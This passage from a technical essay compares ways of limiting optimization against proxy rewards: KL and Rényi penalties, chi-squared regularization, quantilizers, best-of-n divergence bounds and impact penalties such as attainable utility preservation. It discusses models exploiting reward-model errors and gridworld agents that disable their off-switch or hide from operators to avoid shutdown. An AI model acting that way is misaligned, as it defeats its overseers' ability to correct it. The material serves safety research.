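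The bound does not cover power laws such as the 1/x³ tail above, but an order-2 limit still bounds the gain for that tail because its variance is finite. With a budget of 1 nat, a KL limit allows any gain, an order-2 limit allows at most 1.14, and a ratio cap at most 0.59.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a procedure that exploits the weakness of KL. With probability c/ln n it returns the largest of n heavy-tailed draws, and otherwise it returns a random one. Always returning the largest would give a KL divergence of at most ln n nats, so returning it with probability c/ln n gives at most c nats. Yet the expected value of the returned draw grows without limit as n rises. Ordinary best-of-n doesn't have this flaw, because its divergence grows with its score.

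In the language-model experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. One experiment used deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and another used attacks on the reward model, so the results show that the penalties work when the problem is present, but not how common the problem is.

### Chi-squared regularization and squared error

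The most developed alternative to KL for language models is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = Σ π0(a) [π(a)/π0(a) − 1]².

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so a budget for one is also a budget for the other.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to stop a model exploiting the errors in its reward. Their argument rests on how designers measure those errors. A reward model typically learns from responses that the base model produced, so its mean squared error under π0, written ε², can be small. What matters after optimization is its average error under the new policy π. If e(a) is the error on action a, that average is

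Σ π(a) e(a) = Σ π0(a) · [π(a)/π0(a)] · e(a).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of products is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average squared density ratio is 1 + χ², so

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · ε.

Extending a squared-error guarantee from π0 to the new policy therefore requires a bound on the chi-squared divergence, and a bound on KL isn't enough. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates the one-in-a-million catastrophe by 1. Its mean squared error under π0 is 0.000001, so ε = 0.001. A policy within 1 nat of KL from π0 can have an average error of 0.095, or 95 times ε. If the order-2 Rényi divergence is at most 1 nat instead, the average error is at most 0.0016.

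Huang and colleagues built this into direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The original formula uses the logarithm of the density ratio, and their version adds the ratio itself. How much data it needs depends on how well the base model covers the policy the designer hopes to match. Methods without this protection may need data that covers every policy the model could learn.

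*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies the same penalty when the model answers a prompt, with no further training. Its method, inference-time pessimism, uses the straight-line reweighting derived earlier for order 2:

π(a)/π0(a) = max{0, (U(a) − t)/β}.

Here β is the penalty weight on the chi-squared divergence, which is defined with a factor of ½, and t is the threshold. The method draws a set of responses to estimate t, then goes through responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the largest weight is around 10, and a few dozen samples are usually enough. Sampling from a KL-penalized policy in this way could take around e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples because its weights grow exponentially with the score.

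The paper compares how far each method falls short of a good target policy. Let C be the target's average squared density ratio. For any method, there are cases where the shortfall is at least ¼√C · ε, and inference-time pessimism matches this up to a constant if β is well chosen. In some cases, best-of-n has a shortfall of at least roughly ε^(2/3), even with the ideal n. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. This happens because drawing more samples turns up better responses but also more of the reward model's mistakes.

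Pessimism's measured advantage was smaller. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, three sets of test questions and four reward models, pessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-n in 8 of 12 comparisons, though many differences weren't statistically significant. The clearest gap was with the smallest reward model on school mathematics, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. The setup also favoured pessimism, because it used the best β for each task but a fixed n of 8,192.

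The theory helps explain the close results. When each answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy is the base distribution restricted to right answers. Its nonzero density ratios are all equal, so limiting the average squared ratio is no stricter than capping every ratio. Best-of-n with a suitable n is then already close to optimal.

### Choosing the divergence for each prompt

If the best divergence depends on the scores, a designer could choose it separately for each prompt. Hsu and colleagues do this with the adaptive method described earlier, which moves between KL (α = 1) and chi-squared (α = 2). They scale scores to between 0 and 1 and assume that the probability of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). The tail index κ is 1 for uniform scores and larger when more responses score near the maximum.

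The method estimates κ from roughly the top √n scores, which is 32 when n = 1,024. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0),

where κ0 is the median estimate across prompts. A typical prompt therefore gets α = 1.5, and a prompt with three times the median index gets 1.75. The argument for this rule is that exponential reweighting is worth its risk when good responses are rare, but adds divergence for little extra score when many responses are already near the maximum.

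Hsu and colleagues tested three base models with four reward models, drawing from pools of 4,096 responses per prompt. The adaptive method beat every fixed rule on competition mathematics with Mistral-7B and a Gemma reward model, but it only matched best-of-n on multiple-choice questions with a Llama model and a Llama reward model, and only matched pessimism in one school-mathematics test. The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and the formula for α is a heuristic.

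These experiments are evidence against a single exchange rate, because the same number of nats works better at one order for some prompts and at another order for others. They don't test catastrophic Goodhart, although both papers use the term "heavy tails". Hsu and colleagues use it for bounded scores that cluster near their maximum, whereas *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses it for unbounded scores with rare, enormous values.

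### What a ratio cap assumes

Defenders of KL can reply that the ratio cap's guarantee is also conditional. The cap limits expected cost to 1/q times the base's, so it's only useful if the base's expected cost is small. If π0 takes the catastrophic action once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it 10% of the time. That is lower than the 75% possible under a KL budget of the same size, but few designers would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe. Checking that the base probability is as low as one in a million would take millions of trials.

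Taylor's bound on true value also assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey extended it to cases where an action's true value can exceed its proxy score by up to c. The guaranteed value then falls by a further

(1 − q)c/q.

In the earlier example, with uniform scores, q = 0.01 and an average hidden loss of 0.00005, the guaranteed value was 0.99. It drops to zero if hidden gains of 0.01 are possible, because small hidden gains on most actions can offset severe hidden losses on a few. The base then looks harmless on average, but the quantilizer may select those few harmful actions.

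Hidden gains are plausible in open-ended tasks, where ordinary human actions have good effects that nobody thought to include in the score. Quantilizers are better suited to narrow tasks, provided the designer has covered everything important in the score or the demonstrations.

Some methods that combine imitation with optimization have no such guarantee under any of these assumptions. Carey's example is an algorithm that adds an imitation term to the score and then picks the single best action. If actions are continuous, π0 gives any single action probability zero, so the density ratio and the possible loss are both infinite.

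In practice, a small q can weaken the imitation on which the guarantee depends, because it leaves few examples to learn from. The pinball task in Carey's experiments came with only 380 recorded games, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would learn from about four.

### Useful actions that the base rarely takes

A cap strict enough to block rare catastrophes also blocks rare successes. Suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the proxy score correctly identifies the solution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves the problem at most 1% of the time, while a policy with the corresponding KL budget of 4.605 nats can solve it 57% of the time.

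The quantilizer would need its cap loosened to 5,000 to solve the problem half the time, but that would also let the one-in-a-million catastrophe happen once in 200 attempts. A ratio cap treats both actions alike because it depends only on their base probabilities. Whether KL's leniency is an advantage or a danger therefore depends on how reliable the proxy is about rare actions.

The designer can sometimes avoid the choice by improving π0. If extra training on worked solutions raised the model's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 200, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could solve the problem half the time. The cap on the probability of the catastrophe would stay at 100 in a million, as long as the training didn't make the catastrophe more likely.

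## The case that impact weights measure something else

Ratio caps and KL limits restrict how much more often the new policy takes an action than the base distribution π0 does, whereas impact measures penalize an action for its consequences. A divergence from ordinary programming heavily penalizes a coding agent for writing a harmless comment that no programmer has ever written. It barely penalizes the agent for deleting old files, which is routine but can destroy records that nobody has copied.

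Alexander Turner, who devised a well-known impact penalty, argues on his website, TurnTrout, that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals rather than mainly a change in the state of the world. Turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact in this sense because it uses up energy that other projects would need, while making one paperclip leaves enough for almost any of them. Turner still treats impact as a distance, and writes that a good measure is easy to specify and puts catastrophes far away and reasonable plans nearby. But he measures that distance from what would happen if the agent did nothing, so π0 plays no part in it.

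### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) begins with a designer who gives an agent a reward function R, watches what it does, and then corrects R. The correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked equipment that the right goal requires. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue the corrected goal before anyone knows what that goal is. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has the agent preserve its ability to pursue a collection of other goals, in the hope that it will also remain able to pursue the right one.

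The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_k, which needn't include the correct one. For each of them, the Q-value Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect to collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best to maximize R_i. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. The comparison is with the no-op ∅, the action of doing nothing:

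Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, so the method divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/SCALE(s).

Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty sum and SCALE, so their ratio stays the same. This version of SCALE requires positive auxiliary rewards, but a designer can instead divide by the penalty of some mild action. Krakovna and colleagues write the penalty as an average over the auxiliary rewards, which gives the same ratio if SCALE is also an average.

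### A robot between two rooms

Suppose a robot stands in a hall, one step from a workshop and one step from a storeroom. If the robot enters the storeroom, the door locks behind it. Each of the three rooms has its own auxiliary reward, which gives 1 only once, the next time the robot is in that room. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full if the current action earns it, 0.9 if the next action does, and 0.81 if the one after that does.

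| Auxiliary reward | Q-value of waiting | Q-value of going to the workshop | Q-value of going to the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Storeroom | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.29 | 2 |

SCALE is the sum of the first column, 2.8, so the scaled penalty is 0.104 for the workshop and 0.714 for the storeroom.

The robot has to fetch a tool. An adequate tool in the workshop earns a reward of 0.8, and a better one in the storeroom earns 1. Only the robot's first move can earn anything. Without a penalty, it goes to the storeroom and locks itself in. With λ = 0.67, the penalty reduces the workshop's value to 0.8 − 0.069 = 0.731 and the storeroom's to 1 − 0.479 = 0.521, so the robot goes to the workshop. The two moves are equally good at λ = 0.327.

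Now suppose the base distribution comes from the building's staff, who carry keys and fetch the tool from the storeroom 99% of the time. A robot that always goes to the storeroom has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the staff, and one that always goes to the workshop has 4.605 nats. The KL penalty is therefore about 450 times as large for the workshop, although going there has a seventh of the impact.

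The staff have keys and the robot doesn't, so the same action has different consequences for each. Even if 99% of the staff go to the storeroom, their habits therefore don't show that the room is probably fine for the robot to enter. This answers a possible defence of π0, which is that the staff's habits are evidence and the penalty isn't based on them.

### Two choices behind every impact penalty

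Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into a baseline state and a deviation measure, which calculates how far the agent's results are from that baseline. A bad choice of either can give the agent an incentive to do harm.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one example, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has an incentive to take the dish off the belt before the customer reaches it.

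Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. After collecting the reward, it can avoid further penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

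Stepwise inaction, the baseline in AUP, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But a single-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing more, once from its actual state and once from the baseline state, and comparing the two futures.

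For the deviation measure, an obvious candidate is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Once return is impossible, however, this measure is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent could have reached:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max{R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0}.

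Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the agent is already at x and is multiplied by a discount factor for each step the agent needs to get there. (This R is not the reward function.) The measure is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero.

In the example, the Q-values are also the reachabilities of the three rooms. Going to the workshop lowers the hall's reachability by 0.1 and the storeroom's by 0.09, an average loss of 0.063 over the three rooms. Going to the storeroom lowers the reachability of the other two rooms by 0.9 and 1, an average loss of 0.633.

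Relative reachability and AUP share a general form:

d(s; s′) = Σ w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)),

where V_x(s) is the value of state s by some standard x, w_x is a weight, and f summarizes the change. Relative reachability takes each state's reachability as a standard and lets f count only losses. AUP takes each auxiliary reward as a standard and lets f be the absolute value.

Turner and colleagues give a reason to penalize an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Suppose people would shut the agent down if it did nothing. Avoiding shutdown then raises its ability to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize it for hiding from its operators.

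### The 2019 experiments

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds, each designed around one side effect. In Options, the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in Damage it could bump into a pacing person. In Correction, it could disable its off-switch. Offset was the vase on the belt, and in Interference the agent could stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task, and the side effect subtracted 2 from a score that the agent never saw.

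In every trial, the researchers drew the auxiliary rewards at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. The default settings were 30 auxiliary rewards, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

| Agent | Gridworlds it failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Correction, Offset |
| AUP with a model of the world | none |
| AUP without a model | Correction |
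| AUP, starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Offset |
| AUP, losses only | Correction |

Most of the failures match the incentives that the theory predicts. The result for relative reachability reflects the baseline and the rule for gains more than reachability itself. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and an absolute value.

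The agent without a model failed Correction because it could compare only one step at a time. In this gridworld the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the agent would have lost the whole 250 if it had shut down. Agents with a model compare futures several steps ahead, so they measure the full difference.

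Five random rewards, rather than thirty, were enough for the method to work. This suggests that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, at least in worlds this small. If those abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to draw a very large number of rewards before one of them protected the crate.

With a small λ, the agent began to cause side effects in Options. With λ above 1, it never finished the task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and once the episode has ended the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so every Q-value falls to zero. The penalty for that last move is then the whole sum of the Q-values for waiting, which is SCALE itself. The ratio is 1, and the reward for reaching the goal is

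1 − λ.

At λ = 0.67 the net score for finishing is 0.33, and above λ = 1 it is negative, so the agent does better by staying away. The penalty applies even if finishing harms nothing. The threshold is 1 only because the goal is worth 1, and it rises in proportion to the goal's value. If the goal were worth 10, the agent would keep finishing until λ reached 10.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the first agent to act is cautious. This procedure finds a workable λ for one task by trial and error, but doesn't give a value of λ to use for another.

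*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that AUP also avoided side effects in environments more complex than these five worlds, based on Conway's Game of Life, without losing performance on the task. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin et al., 2022) returned to gridworlds to test another family of penalties, based on distance, and found that they prevented side effects while still letting the agent finish its task.

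### A paperclip as the unit of impact

An earlier version of the method, which Turner proposed in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, gives impact a natural unit. The designer builds a device that makes a single paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. ImpactUnit is the penalty for sending that signal, and the agent works it out afresh at every step. The copy of the post on TurnTrout gives the agent's new utility for a plan as

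u′ = u − Σ Penalty(a_k)/(N · ImpactUnit),

where the sum runs over the actions in the plan. The original utility u lies between 0 and 1. The penalty again adds up absolute changes in what the agent could attain, this time over all computable utility functions, with more weight on those that a short program can express. N is a whole number that the designer chooses. The expression 1/(N · ImpactUnit) takes the place of λ, so a larger N means less caution.

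N also acts as a budget. Doing nothing carries no penalty and never scores below 0, and no plan can score above 1 before its penalty. The agent therefore never chooses a plan that it expects to have more than N paperclips' worth of impact.

The post gives the example of an agent whose goal is to paint a floor. The penalty covers four equally weighted goals: the floor is painted, the floor is unpainted, the agent is in a closet, and the agent is not in a closet. Painting makes the second goal unattainable, so the penalty is ¼. With N = 1 and ImpactUnit = 0.5, the scaled penalty is ½, and painting is worth 1 − ½ = ½. The agent paints the floor and then stops. If ImpactUnit were 0.2, the scaled penalty would be 1.25 and the agent would do nothing. Raising N to 2 would lower the scaled penalty to 0.625, and the agent would paint again.

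In another example from the post, an agent expects people to shut it down with 95% probability. Disabling its off-switch would let it pursue all its auxiliary goals. The penalty for disabling it is 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, which is more than any plan could earn, so the agent lets people shut it down.

Turner added several safeguards. Any action the agent expects to raise ImpactUnit gets a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out. The designer can use the smallest nonzero penalty among 50 similar actions as the unit, in case making a paperclip has a large effect. The designer also starts N low and raises it only until the agent becomes useful.

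Commenters doubted that such an agent would do anything useful. One pointed out that a flat penalty of 1.01 for every action except waiting would meet nearly all of Turner's criteria for an impact measure and would stop the agent from ever acting. Taking the smallest of 50 penalties makes this outcome more likely. So does the rule against raising ImpactUnit, because almost any action shifts it slightly, and about half of those shifts will be upwards. Turner conceded this last point.

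Another commenter objected that the paperclip gives impact a unit but doesn't set the size of the rewards. If the rewards are tiny, the agent refuses everything, and if they are large, it accepts too much. Turner replied that u always lies between 0 and 1. This limits the range but doesn't determine where a particular task falls within it. If the best plan improves u by only 0.01 over doing nothing, the agent will use at most a hundredth of its budget on that plan.

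The unit can also change with the length of the agent's time steps. Turner notes that a plan's total penalty can only rise when the designer divides it into smaller steps, because changes that cancelled out within one long step now count separately. Making the paperclip is still a single action, so a budget of N paperclips may allow less if the agent plans in steps of seconds rather than minutes.

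The deepest disagreement was about values. Turner presented the measure as free of human preferences, and a commenter doubted that any measure could be free of them, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent be useful. Krakovna took a similar view on the podcast AXRP (2021), crediting the point to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where you can't tell whether spilling it matters without knowing something about what people want from it. λ can carry some of this information because it represents how much the task is worth compared with whatever the agent disturbs.

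### A price needs a unit

An impact weight λ is the amount of score deducted per unit of impact. The KL coefficient β is the amount deducted per nat, but a nat has one definition, and anyone who knows π0 and the new policy can compute how many nats separate them. A unit of impact depends on the baseline, the deviation measure, the auxiliary rewards, the discount factor and the scaling. In the example of the robot in the hall, the better tool is worth 0.2 more than the adequate one, and the λ above which the robot chooses the workshop depends on the impact measure.

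| Impact measure | Impact of the workshop | Impact of the storeroom | λ above which the robot chooses the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, divided by SCALE | 0.104 | 0.714 | 0.33 |
| AUP, without SCALE | 0.29 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.633 | 0.35 |
| Relative reachability, no discount | 0 | 0.667 | 0.30 |
| Difficulty of returning to the hall, γ = 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.22 |

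All five measures assign more impact to the storeroom. But with λ = 0.25, the robot goes to the workshop under two of them, AUP without SCALE and difficulty of return, and locks itself in under the other three.

In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues ran AUP with λ = 0.67 and relative reachability with λ = 0.2, the latter to match earlier results. These weights aren't comparable either, because they multiply different quantities, so AUP's larger λ doesn't make it more cautious. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be wrong, but even with that belief fixed, a designer would need a different λ for each row of the table. A q or β can't be matched to λ = 0.2 without specifying the impact measure.

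## Converting between quantile size, number of samples and nats

The settings q, n, β and δ all limit the density ratio, so a designer can convert between them by working out the policy each one produces from the same base distribution and score. The quantilizer is the simplest case. Its density ratio is 1/q for every action it keeps, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q), which is 2.30 nats when q = 0.1. Each halving of q adds 0.69 nats.

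The formula assumes that the cut falls between two actions. Suppose a model has only two responses, equally likely, with scores of 0 and 1. With q = 0.1, the cap of 10 would allow the better response a probability of 5, but it can't have more than 1. Its density ratio is 2 and the divergence is ln 2, the same as for q = 0.5. More generally, let s be the base probability of the actions above the cut and b that of the actions tied at the cut. If the tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to π0, then

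KL = (s/q) ln(1/q) + (1 − s/q) ln[(1 − s/q)/b],

which is never more than ln(1/q).

A designer can avoid splitting ties by fixing a score instead of a fraction. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a chosen score. It is a quantilizer whose q is the base probability of reaching that score, so its divergence is exactly ln(1/q). If q is unknown, the number of draws M gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1). For example, if the fourth draw is the first to reach the score, the estimate is 1.83 nats. The average estimate over many runs approaches ln(1/q).

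### The density of best-of-n

Let F be a response's rank, meaning the fraction of base samples that score below it. All n samples rank below u with probability uⁿ, and differentiating this gives the density ratio of best-of-n:

π/π0 = n·F^(n−1).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same expression and compares it with the density of Boltzmann tilting. The two are identical if the score is ln F and β = 1/(n − 1), because exp[(n − 1) ln F] is F^(n−1).

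The ratio is largest at the top rank, where it equals n. For n = 10 it is 10 at the top, 3.9 at rank 0.9 and 0.02 at rank 0.5. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln F, and the average of ln F under best-of-n is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n is also a quantilizer with a random q. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a base sample that scored higher, so q is the base probability of scoring higher than the runner-up. The average of q is 2/(n + 1), or 0.18 for n = 10, and the average of 1/q is n. For n = 10, these quantilizers have an average divergence of 1.93 nats, but best-of-10 has a divergence of only 1.40 nats because mixing them evens out the density ratios.

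### When the formula is too high

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Many papers on language models, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated it as exact. The formula's derivation treats rank as continuous, but a language model has a finite number of possible responses, and each one occupies an interval of ranks. The density ratio must be constant across that interval, and replacing a varying ratio with its average lowers the KL divergence.

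Their example is a model with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n samples are that response, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 10, the true divergence is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. As n grows, the true divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.693, from below, while the formula grows without limit, reaching 5.91 at n = 1,000.

The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent base samples are identical. For example, if no response has a probability above one in two million, the formula for n = 100 is accurate to within 0.01 nats. Long answers from a language model usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues asked a Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula's value was already much too high at n = 20.

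The error becomes large once n is big enough for the samples to contain the best response many times. The divergence can also level off at a smaller n. In another of their examples, the best of five responses has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are about equally likely. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.62 nats, but the true value is 1.41, because the procedure almost always returns the second-best response. The divergence rises again when n is near 10,000 and the best response starts to appear in the samples.

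Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only n and the base probability ε of the response that the procedure returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}.

When nε is small, this is close to the original formula. When nε is large, it is close to ln(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always returns that response. For the coin with n = 10, the estimate is 0.687 nats and the true value is 0.685. They conjecture that the average of this estimate is never below the true divergence, and found no exception in tens of thousands of random trials. A single estimate can be far off if a rare, high-scoring response appears in some sets of samples but not others.

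Because the old formula can only overstate the divergence, published comparisons that used it made best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

### The exchange rate depends on the order

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the bound to other divergences. For the Rényi divergence of order α, best-of-n satisfies

D_α ≤ 1/(α − 1) · ln[nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)].

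The bound is exact when scores are continuous and every response has its own score. A quantilizer then has the same divergence at every order, while the divergence of best-of-n sampling varies with the order, so the q that matches a given n also depends on the order.

| Order α | Divergence of best-of-10 | Divergence of best-of-100 | q that matches best-of-100 | n that matches q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
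| 1 (KL) | 1.40 | 3.62 | 0.027 | 271 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 3.92 | 0.020 | about 200 |
| ∞ (ratio cap) | 2.30 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 100 |

For large n, the matching q is about e/n by KL, 2/n by Rényi divergence of order 2, and 1/n by the ratio cap. If the designer hasn't chosen an order, a conversion between q and n is therefore uncertain by a factor of at most e (about 2.7). That factor is small compared with the range of n that people use, from a handful to thousands.

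The conversion fails if the designer computes KL by averaging over the base distribution instead of the new policy. Mroueh gives this KL as n − 1 − ln n for best-of-n, which is 94.4 nats for best-of-100. For a quantilizer, it is infinite at every q below 1, because the quantilizer gives zero probability to some actions that the base takes.

### Uniform scores at an equal cap and at equal KL

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-n has an expected score of n/(n + 1), and a quantilizer has one of 1 − q/2. When β is small, Boltzmann tilting has an expected score of about 1 − β, a largest density ratio of about 1/β and a KL divergence of about ln(1/β) − 1. The table compares the three rules first with the largest density ratio set to 10, then with the KL divergence set to that of best-of-10.

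| Held equal | Rule | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 |
| Ratio cap | Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 |
| Ratio cap | Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.900 |
| KL | Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 0.877 |
| KL | Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.9091 |
| KL | Boltzmann, β = 0.0905 | 11 | 1.40 | 0.9095 |

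The quantilizer has the highest score at an equal cap because it raises the probability of every action in the top tenth by the full factor of 10. Best-of-10 reaches that factor only at the very top, and it returns a score below 0.9 in 35% of runs, compared with 37% for Boltzmann tilting with β = 0.1.

At equal KL the order reverses. The cost in KL of moving a little more probability to an action depends on that action's density ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.246 has the same ratio at a score of 0.76 as at a score of 1, so moving a little probability from the first to the second would raise the expected score at almost no cost in KL. Boltzmann tilting has already made all such trades, since its ratio rises with the score at exactly the rate that balances gain against cost. Best-of-10 comes very close because F^(n−1) is nearly exponential near the top rank, with 1/β close to n. (Equal KL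 still doesn't make the policies equally safe, as their different caps indicate.)

A designer who wants to limit the number of samples may prefer the quantilizer, because rewind-and-repeat with q = 0.1 takes 10 draws on average, the same number as best-of-10, and has a higher expected score. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n makes better use of KL and rewind-and-repeat makes better use of computation.

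### Normally distributed scores

If the score instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Boltzmann tilting shifts the whole distribution up by 1/β without changing its shape. The KL divergence is then 1/(2β²) nats, so the gain is √(2·KL). Mroueh proves that no policy can gain more than √(2·KL) standard deviations when the score's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. This limit would explain why researchers keep finding in experiments that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

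At a KL of 1.40 nats, the largest possible gain is 1.67 standard deviations. Boltzmann tilting reaches it with β = 0.597, while best-of-10 gains 1.54 and the quantilizer gains 1.28. At a ratio cap of 10, the quantilizer gains 1.75 and best-of-10 still gains 1.54. Boltzmann tilting can't satisfy this cap because its density ratio grows exponentially with the score, which has no upper limit. With β = 0.597, the ratio is about 200 at a score of 4 and about 5,700 at a score of 6. The match between n and 1/β is therefore specific to uniform scores, but the formulas linking q, n and KL still hold.

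### Bits of optimization

Some writers on AI safety measure optimization in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) defines it as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random selection would produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits.

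Every action that a q-quantilizer takes is in the top fraction q, so its optimization power on Yudkowsky's measure is at least log₂(1/q), or 6.64 bits for q = 0.01. This minimum equals the quantilizer's KL divergence from π0 in bits, but optimization power and KL divergence differ in general. An ordinary sample from π0 averages 1.44 bits of optimization power, while the KL divergence of π0 from itself is zero. Subtracting 1.44 bits from the quantilizer's average optimization power gives exactly log₂(1/q), but the same subtraction for best-of-10 gives 2.78 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 2.02 bits.

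Bits also measure a solution's rank, not its value. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, half of them at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

According to one objection to quantilizers, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵏ performs about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to k bits. Safety researchers generally don't trust an output limit to contain a highly capable system, so by this argument they shouldn't trust a quantilizer either.

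The argument has two halves:

- The quantilizer matches the optimizer. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, it gives the best k-bit strategy a probability of at least 2^−(k+c) for some constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(k+c) then takes only strategies that are at least as good.
- The optimizer matches the quantilizer. A short program can generate a fixed list of pseudo-random samples from π0. One of the first few multiples of 2ᵏ entries is very likely to be in the top fraction 2⁻ᵏ, and the optimizer can name that entry in slightly more than k bits.

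The first half depends on the choice of π0. Suppose π0 is human behaviour, and a particular 20-bit message has the highest proxy score but would cause a catastrophe. People would send it once in a trillion attempts. An optimizer with 20 bits of output sends it every time. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰ sends it about once in a million attempts at most, because it can multiply the message's base probability by no more than 2²⁰. The assumption behind the first half fails here because π0 gives the message almost no probability even though it is short.

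The second half holds for the score but leaves out the bits needed to describe π0. The program has to sample from π0, so if π0 is a language model, the program could include billions of parameters unless the optimizer can call an existing copy. Even a modest constant matters for safety because each extra bit doubles the ratio cap, so ten extra bits would multiply the permitted expected cost by 1,024.

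The equivalence is much closer if π0 favours short descriptions, for example if it picks programs at random. Every k-bit strategy then has a density ratio of at most 2^(k+c), so the optimizer has nearly the same guarantee as the quantilizer. But that guarantee is of little use, because nobody has reason to think random programs are safe.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

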